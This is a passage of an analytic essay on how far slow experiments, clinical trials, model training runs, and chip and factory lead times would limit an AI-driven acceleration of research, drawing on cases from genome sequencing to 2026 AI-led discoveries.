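Loosemore and Goertzel's argument also requires that capable researchers find much faster ways to experiment. DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome, is probably their best example. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, from 1990 to 2003. By 2022 a team at Stanford University had sequenced a patient's genome in just over five hours, more than 20,000 times faster. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the Stanford team could use the earlier genome as a guide. Costs fell even further, from about $95 million per human genome in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according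 to the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

Nobody in 1990 could have worked out a sequencing laboratory's speed limit from the biology of DNA. To that extent, the historical record supports Loosemore and Goertzel's warning against mistaking current laboratory practices for laws of nature.

Most of the gain, however, came from running many experiments at once. The machines that did most of the sequencing for the Human Genome Project read 96 fragments of DNA at a time, in runs of a few hours. The large machines that replaced them read billions of fragments at a time, in runs that usually last one or two days. Each run takes longer, but sequencing as a whole became faster because a genome can be cut into short pieces that are read at the same time.

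Ingenuity did shorten the individual experiment with one newer method, nanopore sequencing. It pulls a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and reads it from changes in an electric current, at several hundred letters a second, far faster than the older machines could read any one fragment. The Stanford team used this method and also divided the sample among 48 devices.

The inventions themselves took a long time. The biochemist David Deamer sketched the idea of nanopore sequencing in 1989, and the first commercial device reached users in 2014. Two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, conceived the most widely used of the parallel methods in 1997, and their company sold its first machine in 2006. Once the field was established, improvement was quick. Baruffaldi and Gaessler note that the productivity of sequencing machines doubled almost every year during the 1990s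 and early 2000s. More research labour would surely have shortened the 25 years between Deamer's sketch and a product, but researchers would still have had to make, test and modify proteins with a suitable hole over many rounds.

### Drug development

Drug companies had access to all these advances, but their research still became less productive. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly eightyfold fall over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with the name spelled backwards.

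Meanwhile, the tools for finding drugs had improved enormously. Scannell and his colleagues estimate that new methods of synthesis in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein about tenfold.

Laboratory work on new drugs became faster, but testing them in patients became slightly slower. The economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen used confidential company data to estimate how long drug development takes, first in 2003 and again in 2016. The time from the first human test to approval averaged 90 months for drugs first tested in people between 1983 and 1994, and 97 months for those first tested between 1995 and 2007. The earlier stage, from making a molecule to giving it to a person, shrank from more than four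 years to less than three. The estimated cost of an approved drug, including failures, more than doubled after inflation.

Amdahl's law explains why the whole process did not become much faster, but not why drugs became much more expensive to develop. Scannell and his colleagues blame several things, including competition from older drugs. A new medicine for high blood pressure has to beat cheap pills that already work well, so companies must run larger trials to detect smaller benefits. They also suspect that the industry relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules.

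Scannell developed this last point with Jim Bosley in 2016. About nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because the animals or cell cultures in which they worked were a poor guide to patients. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts results in people can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. This supports both sides of the argument. Better judgement about which tests to use could be extremely valuable, as Loosemore and Goertzel would expect, but researchers need results from patients to find out how well a test predicts them.

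The decline described by Eroom's law stopped around 2010. A 2020 analysis co-written by Scannell attributed much of the change to better information, including genetic evidence about which proteins to target. Cheap sequencing thus seems to have helped drug development eventually, though the benefit took years to appear and has been far smaller than the improvement in sequencing.

### Biological and regulatory waits

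Drug development is slow partly because of biology and partly because of rules that governments could change. The time regulators spend reviewing a finished application is easy to measure. It made up about 16 of the 97 months in the 2016 estimate, so approving every drug on the day of application would have made the process only 1.2 times faster. But regulators also influence how many trials a company must run, how large they are and what they have to prove, and these effects are much harder to separate from the biology.

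The COVID-19 vaccines suggest what is possible when money and official attention are plentiful. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the remaining work took another 340 days.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Design | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 63 |
| First human tests and preparation for the large trial | 133 |
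| Large trial, up to the application | 126 |
| Review by the US regulator | 18 |

Moderna's whole process was more than eight times faster than the 97-month average for drugs. The company overlapped stages that are usually completed one after another, and the US government paid for large-scale manufacturing before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked. Years of earlier research on related viruses also helped. Moderna found no way to make bodies respond faster, so much of the usual delay is evidently a matter of money and procedure.

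The 126 days of the large trial were harder to shorten. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days and left the trial just as long. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose, which adds up to about 88 days. The two-month requirement had a biological basis, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Moderna also had to wait for enough of its 30,000 volunteers to catch the disease. Recruiting more volunteers or infecting some of them on purpose would have shortened that wait, but regulators and most ethicists opposed deliberate infection at the time.

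A trial of a vaccine against a fast-spreading infection is close to the best case for speed, because the result appears within weeks. Alzheimer's disease progresses so slowly that the main trial of the drug lecanemab treated people for 18 months. Even perfect regulation would not have sped up the decline that the trial had to measure.

Researchers can sometimes avoid such waits by measuring something that changes earlier. Early trials of HIV drugs counted how many patients developed AIDS or died. Once researchers had shown that the amount of virus in the blood predicted those outcomes, a trial could measure that instead and give a useful answer in months. Loosemore and Goertzel expect capable experimenters to make this kind of improvement, and a more intelligent researcher might find many more early signs.

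An early sign can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats predicted sudden death. When a large trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of the others. The reasoning was sensible and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but doctors learned only from the slower trial that this early sign was a bad substitute for survival. Once a slow trial has confirmed a good early sign, though, many later trials can use it without repeating the wait.

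### How far the evidence can be stretched

All these changes were small compared with what an intelligence explosion would involve. Waldinger estimated the effect of losing a tenth of a department, and the Soviet émigrés increased the number of American mathematicians by about 1%. The eighteenfold increase in chip research took four decades, during which companies also bought more and better equipment. Nobody has observed a thousandfold rise in research labour, and none of these cases includes even a tenfold rise with equipment held fixed.

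Waldinger's result can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose his four-to-one ratio describes the importance of staff relative to experiments. Two simple formulas fit that ratio for small changes, and both give a rate of 1 when staff and experiments are each at their present level of 1.

| Formula for the rate of progress | 10% fewer staff | 1,000 times the staff, same experiments |
|---|---|---|
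| staff^0.8 × experiments^0.2 | 8.1% slower | 251 times faster |
| 1 / (0.8/staff + 0.2/experiments) | 8.2% slower | 5 times faster |

The second formula is Amdahl's law, with experiments as the 20% that does not speed up. If a laboratory loses a tenth of its staff, the two formulas' predictions differ by a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too little for any historical study to detect. If staff increases a thousandfold, the first formula predicts about fifty times as much progress as the second.

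## AI-led discovery with and without laboratory work

None of the historical cases added a large amount of research labour while leaving equipment unchanged. AI companies now come close to this when they set thousands of agents to work on one question for a few days. Their results from 2026 needed very different amounts of physical testing, and in several cases we can compare how long the thinking and the testing took.

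### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Scientific American, such a check all but guarantees that a proof is correct.

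If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done about 100 years of non-stop work in less than four days. The only equipment they needed was computers. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Even here, some steps had to wait for others. OpenAI first spread its agents over several famous unsolved problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and showed that these can break down too. OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes only after that, and gave them the Euler solution to build on. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, more than half of the 88 hours had passed before the main effort began.

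The agents also had human work to build on. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year pursuing an earlier idea with the help of Anthropic's models, and solved a version of the Euler problem in August. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method, and OpenAI denies having seen any of their work. OpenAI's effort took 88 hours, but it used a much more capable model than the public had, so it is unclear whether the difference in time came from having more agents or better ones.

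### Proteins designed in two days and tested in three weeks

A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. An AI can design one on a computer, but someone has to make it to find out whether it binds. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two of Anthropic's models 16 targets and long instructions on how to run a design project. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, the models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of 15 targets had at least one binder.

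Twist Bioscience, one of the laboratories, tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks, according to its *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Testing therefore took up to ten times as long as the longest design session.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that protein engineers needed months to design a binder for one target before AI tools existed. If design took three months and testing took three weeks, a round of work lasted about 16 weeks. A round now lasts a little over three weeks, which is about five times faster. Designing the proteins instantly would save only two more days.

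Better design has also made most of the tests unnecessary. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects had to test between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones need tens or hundreds. More computing power per target seems to help further. When one of the models worked on 14 targets in a single session, with a computing budget of $50,000, 26.7% of its designs bound. When it worked on one target at a time, with $10,000 for each, or nearly three times as much per target, 35.1% did. The two sets of targets differ slightly, but the figures suggest that more computing can replace some laboratory work.

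Fewer tests do not necessarily mean an earlier result, though. If a project needs one good binder, testing takes about three weeks, whether 5% or 50% of the designs work. It takes longer if the laboratory cannot test all the designs together or if a failed round forces the team to start another.

One target clumped together in the test at both laboratories, so the measurements of its 120 designs were meaningless. Better designs would not have solved this problem. The team would need a different way of measuring to learn whether any of the 120 bound to the target.

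OpenAI tried a similar task in November with a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the model designs proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized models still supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The model did much better when it started from molecules that already worked. When it rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

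### Old experiments in place of new ones

These projects were quick partly because laboratories had already done decades of relevant experiments. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the clearest case. Measuring one protein's shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven shapes. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 each. By the summer of 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every measured shape used in training.

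Kelly was therefore too pessimistic in arguing that intelligence cannot get far with existing data. A better method extracted an enormous number of useful answers from biologists' published measurements. This was possible only because thousands of laboratories had measured the right thing in a standard form. AlphaFold's developers found that its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with new measurements and found that even predictions made with very high confidence were sometimes wrong in places. They recommended treating AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses.

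The models that designed binders for Anthropic drew on the same body of past work, so their 48 hours of thinking made use of many earlier tests. They ranked their candidates partly with ESMFold2, a program from the research organization Biohub that builds on a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Shanehsazzadeh chose the ranking method by checking it against 3,532 older designs, 391 of which had bound in laboratory tests.

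Other parts of medicine have much less data to learn from. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year, so even an AI that learned perfectly from past successes would have few examples of what a new kind of molecule does in patients.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

An archive helps less when the question is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an unusual group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for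 one of the enzymes, in a virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has similar repeats.

Anthropic estimates that experts would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, but others may already have done it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist, whose team had been sharing its research with Claude, says the finding matched the team's work.

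Human scientists then did the laboratory work, which showed that the virus copies the repeats into separate short RNAs while it infects a cell, so the repeats are active. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) mentions that Anthropic had opened its laboratory only that spring, so its own experiments cannot have taken much more than six months.

The system's function is still unknown, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), last updated on 28 October. To find it, biologists will have to work out what the short RNAs attach to and what a neighbouring protein does. The agents could suggest possible functions in an afternoon, but each serious candidate needs a test in living cells.

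CRISPR took far longer to understand. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, but nobody proved that it defends bacteria against viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Experiments caused only part of that delay. Few people were interested in the repeats for most of the period, and the best clue came in the early 2000s from comparing the DNA between the repeats with the DNA of known viruses. A thousand attentive AI agents would probably have noticed the match as soon as the databases contained enough viruses, but they would still have had to wait for that data.

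### Self-driving laboratories

If testing now takes longer than thinking, the obvious next step is to automate it. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots mix the ingredients and run it, and instruments measure the result. The software then updates its predictions and chooses the next experiment, so the work can continue all night without a person.

Part of the gain comes from choosing experiments well. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji and colleagues (2025) collected published comparisons between software that does this and simpler strategies, such as choosing experiments at random. The median laboratory reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments as the simpler strategy needed. The advantage tended to be larger when there were more ingredients and settings to vary, which is where human intuition is weakest.

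The rest comes mostly from working without pause. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried 355 recipes for 58 inorganic compounds in 17 days, about 21 recipes a day, and reported making 41 of the compounds. Its robots weighed and mixed powders quickly, but each sample still had to spend hours in a furnace. Slow chemical reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 failures. Faster experiments are also of little use if the software misreads the results. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements that the software had used to identify the products, and argued that the laboratory had not made any new materials.

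In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger example, in which GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and reduced the cost by 40%. The tests ran in only six rounds, so on average GPT-5 had to wait for about 6,000 tests to run before it could use the results.

Researchers sometimes shorten the experiment itself. A team at North Carolina State University used to wait up to an hour for each chemical reaction to finish before measuring it. In 2025 it began varying the ingredients continuously as they flowed through a tube and taking a measurement every half-second. The new method produced at least ten times as much data in the same time. This is the kind of improvement Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, and people found it without superhuman help. It works for reactions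 that take place in a flowing liquid and that a sensor can track, but reactions of powders in a furnace need a different method.

### Results that depend on patients

An AI can read a breast X-ray in seconds, but finding out whether using it helps women takes years. Swedish clinics screened about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022, with AI supporting the radiologists for half of them. Researchers knew by 2023 that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. To find out whether it also led to fewer cancers appearing between screenings, they had to follow the women for two years. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it.

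A more intelligent AI would have had to wait just as long for this trial's results. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by testing a new system on stored X-rays of women whose later health they already know. Such a test shows within days which cancers the system would have flagged, but not how radiologists would have responded to its advice or whether the women would have been better off.

Drugs take even longer. Rentosertib is probably the most advanced drug for which AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.

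| Stage of rentosertib | Date |
|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | 2019 |
| Insilico chooses the molecule | February 2021 |
| First dose in a person | November 2021 |
| Mid-stage trial in patients begins | Mid-2023 |
| Insilico announces the results | November 2024 |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes them | June 2025 |

Insilico took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a molecule, including the time spent making and testing fewer than 80 candidates. Safety studies and trials took the next 45 months. If the first stage had taken no time, the whole process up to November 2024 would have been only 1.4 times faster.

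But biology accounted for only part of those 45 months. Each of the 71 patients in the mid-stage trial took the drug or a placebo for just 12 weeks, while the whole trial lasted well over a year, mainly because the doctors had to find suitable patients. Faster recruitment could save months even if the treatment period stayed the same. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but with so few patients, a larger trial will have to confirm them.

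Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further ahead under a looser definition of AI design. Its inventors relied largely on physics simulations, with some machine learning. Its owner, Takeda, started the final trials in late 2023 and reported success in December 2025. No AI-discovered drug had full US approval by August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

### Amodei's forecast for biology

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed thinking about such differences in terms of the marginal return to intelligence. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much a factory's output would rise with one more worker or machine. Amodei suggests five things that can keep the return to intelligence low: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws, and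 the laws of physics. He expects these to limit AI heavily at first, and much less once it has had time to find ways around them.

He forecasts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, especially new tools for measuring or changing cells, and that a few very capable people make them. One of his examples is CRISPR, which was known for decades before anybody saw its use for gene editing. He doesn't expect a far larger speed-up because experiments take a certain amount of time and some things can be learned only through a minimum number of rounds, although many experiments can run together in each round.

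Amodei is closer to the sceptics than Loosemore and Goertzel were. He accepts that the need to run some experiments one after another limits the pace of discovery, but he puts that limit at about ten times the present pace.

In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2025), the biologist and writer Niko McCarty argues that intelligence alone will not achieve the progress Amodei forecasts, because experiments in biology are slow and expensive and biologists still cannot measure much of what happens inside a cell. McCarty therefore wants to improve laboratory methods first. Amodei could reply that AI researchers would start by doing that, so the disagreement is about how long it would take. If biology continued at its normal pace for five years while the new methods were being developed, the next five years would have to bring 95 years' worth of progress to fit a century into ten years, which is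 19 times the normal pace.

Amodei has not lowered the forecast since. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still considers the possibility of a century of medical progress in a few years. The 2026 cases neither confirm nor refute the forecast. Designing a binder is now perhaps five times faster, and rentosertib's trials ran at an ordinary pace, but both relied on existing laboratory methods and on AI less capable than the kind he has in mind.

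### Other differences between the fields

It would be easy to conclude that mathematics is fast because it has no experiments and biology is slow because it does.

| Result | Time for thinking | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours |
| Claude's protein binders | 24 to 48 hours | Less than three weeks |
| Enzyme system | 21 hours | Up to about six months, function still unknown |
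| Rentosertib | 18 months, including laboratory work | 45 months, up to the mid-stage results |

But the fields also differ in how easily anyone can check an answer. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof. A binding test also gives a fairly clear answer, but to a much narrower question than whether the protein would make a good drug. There is no standard test for what an unfamiliar enzyme does. Easy checking also helps companies train AI, because a computer can mark a model's answers to millions of problems. The skill of AI mathematicians may therefore explain the speed of the Navier–Stokes proof as much as the absence of laboratory work does.

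Software also slows biology research. Anthropic describes how databases and websites built for people get in the way of AI agents, and compares this with the week that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lost to clicking through web pages while trying to launch a small app. These delays are much easier to reduce than the time an experiment on mice takes, because databases can be rewritten.

Companies also publish mostly their successes. OpenAI's agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems they attempted, and only about 130 billion of these were for Navier–Stokes. The company took agents off the other prize problems when it saw a better prospect, so nobody knows how long those problems would have taken.

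AI research, like mathematics, needs no laboratory, but a proof checker can't show that a new training method will produce a better model. Someone has to train a model with the method and measure its performance, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

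## Waiting times in AI development: training runs, chips and factories

Loosemore and Goertzel expected faster hardware to be an AI's quickest improvement, and they also relied on it as a fallback. If software turned out to be too complicated for an AI to improve, the AI could look for hardware that ran a thousand times faster instead. Today, the AI would have to wait for somebody to design and make a chip, and perhaps build a factory for it, which can take years.

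They accepted that hardware could slow the start of an explosion. If the first human-level AI needed a supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million, so there would be few copies of the AI at first. Current AI needs enormous computers mainly for training. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips. The first AI able to do all of AI research might be much less efficient. If it had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, but the company could run them without building more hardware.

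### Physical work in the three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops (better software, better chips and more chips) that involve very different amounts of physical work. Every step in the software loop, including training each new model, runs on existing computers.

In the chip technology loop, a factory has to make each new chip design before anyone can use it. Sometimes an existing factory can do this, but a new production process, such as one for smaller transistors, also requires experiments on real wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) and often new machines.

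Nearly all the work in the chip production loop is physical. It includes building factories, the machines inside them, and the data centres and power plants that the extra chips need.

### Why training runs last for months

The longest wait in the software loop is usually for training. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then goes through a shorter period of fine-tuning to adjust its behaviour and sharpen particular skills. Davidson says in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that training a leading model takes about three months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. An outside commentator estimates in *GPT 6*, a page on LifeArchitect.ai,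 that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 from about January to July 2026.

Companies choose to make these runs long, because a longer run on the same chips produces a better model. The disadvantage is that a company that starts early is largely stuck with the methods and chips it had at the start, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date and that methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before the deadline, so its result is proportional to

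*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. Together they improve by a factor of 4.05 a year, so *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure. If the trend it measured continued, leading runs would reach that length in about 2027.

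The same formula suggests that runs would become shorter during an intelligence explosion. If training methods improved ten times as fast while chips improved at the usual rate, *g* would be 11.3 and the best length would be about a month. AI has not shortened runs so far. Companies have used more efficient methods mostly to train more capable models, not to finish sooner, so the length of current runs is a poor guide to how short they could be.

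### Four generations a year

Training time is one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion that Eth and Davidson discuss, along with the fixed supply of compute for experiments. Each generation of AI may be able to design a successor only somewhat better than itself. If training each successor takes three months, at most four generations fit into a year, however fast the AIs think.

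Four generations could still bring a lot of progress. If each run used methods ten times as efficient as the last, the fourth would use methods 1,000 times as efficient as the first. The limit therefore matters most if each generation can make only a small improvement.

Eth and Davidson's main workaround is to use part of every gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. They estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months, so a thirtyfold gain takes about two and a half years at the current pace. If AI made research ten times faster, the same gain would take about three months.

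Shorter runs allow many more generations in the same time. The figures below assume that each run starts as soon as the last one ends.

| Length of the training runs | Generations completed in a year |
|---|---|
| 90 days every time | 4 |
| 90 days at first, then 20% shorter each time | 7 |
| 30 days every time | 12 |
| 90 days at first, then a third shorter each time, but never less than a week | 22 |

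Without a minimum length, the training runs in the last row would take 90 days, then 60, then 40 and so on, and would never total more than 270 days however many there were. Eth and Davidson suggest that training times could eventually approach zero. But a training run is a long series of small updates, each building on the one before, so extra chips can shorten it only up to a point. The company also needs time to test the new model. Nobody knows what the minimum would be, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 30 days instead of a week, the number of generations in the last row would fall from 22 to 8.

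### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note. In his median case, ignoring retraining, AI software has to double in quality five times before the pace of improvement doubles. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes only about 20% longer. The effect is much greater in an extremely fast explosion, where retraining would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

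This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in his equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
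|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Real AI would reach some limit before it became infinitely capable, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the number of months. Retraining makes the explosion last 2 to 3.5 times as long but does not prevent it. Davidson concludes that an explosion would probably take at least ten months if the first training run took three months, unless companies could greatly improve their models without retraining them. If the estimate of six months for GPT-6 is right, the delay could be longer than any in the table.

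### Improving a model without retraining it

Companies can improve a finished model with brief fine-tuning, better instructions, or extra software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times the compute.

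Recent release dates suggest that a company doesn't have to wait for one full training run to end before starting on the next improvement. Epoch AI's record of leading models includes four that OpenAI released between December 2025 and April 2026, about six weeks apart on average: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Either their training runs overlapped or some of the models shared a run. Overlapping runs would help less in an intelligence explosion, because a model that is still in training can't help design the next one.

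Eth and Davidson accept that the methods that avoid long training runs might stop producing large gains. The pace of progress would then depend again on how much companies could shorten the runs.

### Designing and making a chip

An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to design, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Engineers choose the architecture, check that the circuits will work, optimize them and prepare for manufacture. They do most of this on computers, so faster thinking could shorten it a lot. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. They had taken nine months to get from the first design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory (OpenAI, 2026).

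OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, but Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear how much the companies used AI. Comments by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about its chip work with Broadcom suggest that AI saved a modest amount of time. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that AI shortened the schedule by weeks, and that the models found about twenty improvements that would have taken people another month. Saving a few weeks would explain only a small part of the difference between nine months and eighteen.

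Manufacturing takes about six months more. According to the trade publication EMSNow, an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to pass through a factory, in as many as 1,400 steps. Epoch AI estimates that the finished AI chip takes another ten weeks to ship. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and final tests take about eight of those weeks.

EmbeddedRelated explains that wafers spend most of their time in the factory queueing for machines, so most of the delay isn't due to physics or chemistry. A factory could finish each wafer much sooner by processing fewer of them, but it would then make fewer chips. It can also move an urgent test wafer to the front of every queue, but it can't do this for all its wafers. An AI could therefore get a test chip much sooner than a million finished ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, already uses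 AI to improve its scheduling and processes, and SemiWiki reports that this has reduced production times.

If design takes 18 months and manufacture takes six, instant design would let each generation of chips be developed at most four times as fast. A nine-month design, like Jalapeño's, would make development 1.6 times as fast. To exceed a fourfold speed-up, an AI would have to shorten manufacturing too.

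### Building factories and data centres

The times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Project | Typical time | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of AI chips | 1–2 years | Construction and delivery of equipment |
| Very large data centre with its own power plant | 2–3 years | Power supply, and construction in stages |
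| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | A wait of 12 to 18 months for machines, then installation and adjustment |
| New factory for the most advanced chips | 4–5 years | Permits and planning, then about three years of construction |

Money and urgency can make waits much shorter, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. Elon Musk's company xAI completed Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days. Global Semi Research, an analysts' newsletter, reports that TSMC plans to refit an existing factory to process an extra 25,000 wafers a month within a year. TSMC can do this quickly because it already has the building and the staff.

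A shortage of machines is harder to overcome. Much of the equipment for the most advanced chips comes from one Dutch company, ASML, which would need more parts and skilled workers to deliver it faster. AI could help design better machines and eventually control robots that build them, but those robots would also have to be built.

TSMC is expanding faster than ever, mainly by opening more factories at once. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five factories for its newest process, 2nm, were due to begin increasing production in 2026. Building several factories at once increases the number of chips TSMC can make, but it doesn't make any of the factories open sooner. SemiWiki reports that TSMC plans to increase its 2nm capacity by about 70% between 2026 and 2028, or roughly 30% a year. By comparison, if AI software doubles in efficiency every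 six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, it becomes four times as efficient each year. AI companies' total computing power can grow faster than TSMC's capacity, because chips improve and AI companies can buy a larger share of them. But if demand suddenly increased, it would still take years to build many new factories.

### Learning from robots and users

Some of what AI has to learn isn't available on any computer, such as how cloth folds or how firmly a robot should hold a wet glass. In 2022 a team at Google presented RT-1, a model for controlling robots, trained on about 130,000 demonstrations. Each demonstration was short, but collecting them all took 17 months because the team had only 13 robots. With enough people to guide them, a thousand robots could in principle have done the same 221 robot-months of work in about a week.

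Simulation can replace some of this data. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by giving it about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. The researchers randomly varied the cube's size, the friction and many other conditions so that the hand would learn to cope with those it met in the real world. The training worked, but the real hand solved the cube from the hardest starting positions in only 20% of attempts.

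Simulation works perfectly when somebody can write down all the rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in about three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself. Nobody can write down all the rules for a robot hand made of rubber and metal, so researchers have to compare the simulation with the real hand and correct it. A more intelligent AI would probably need fewer comparisons, but it would still need some.

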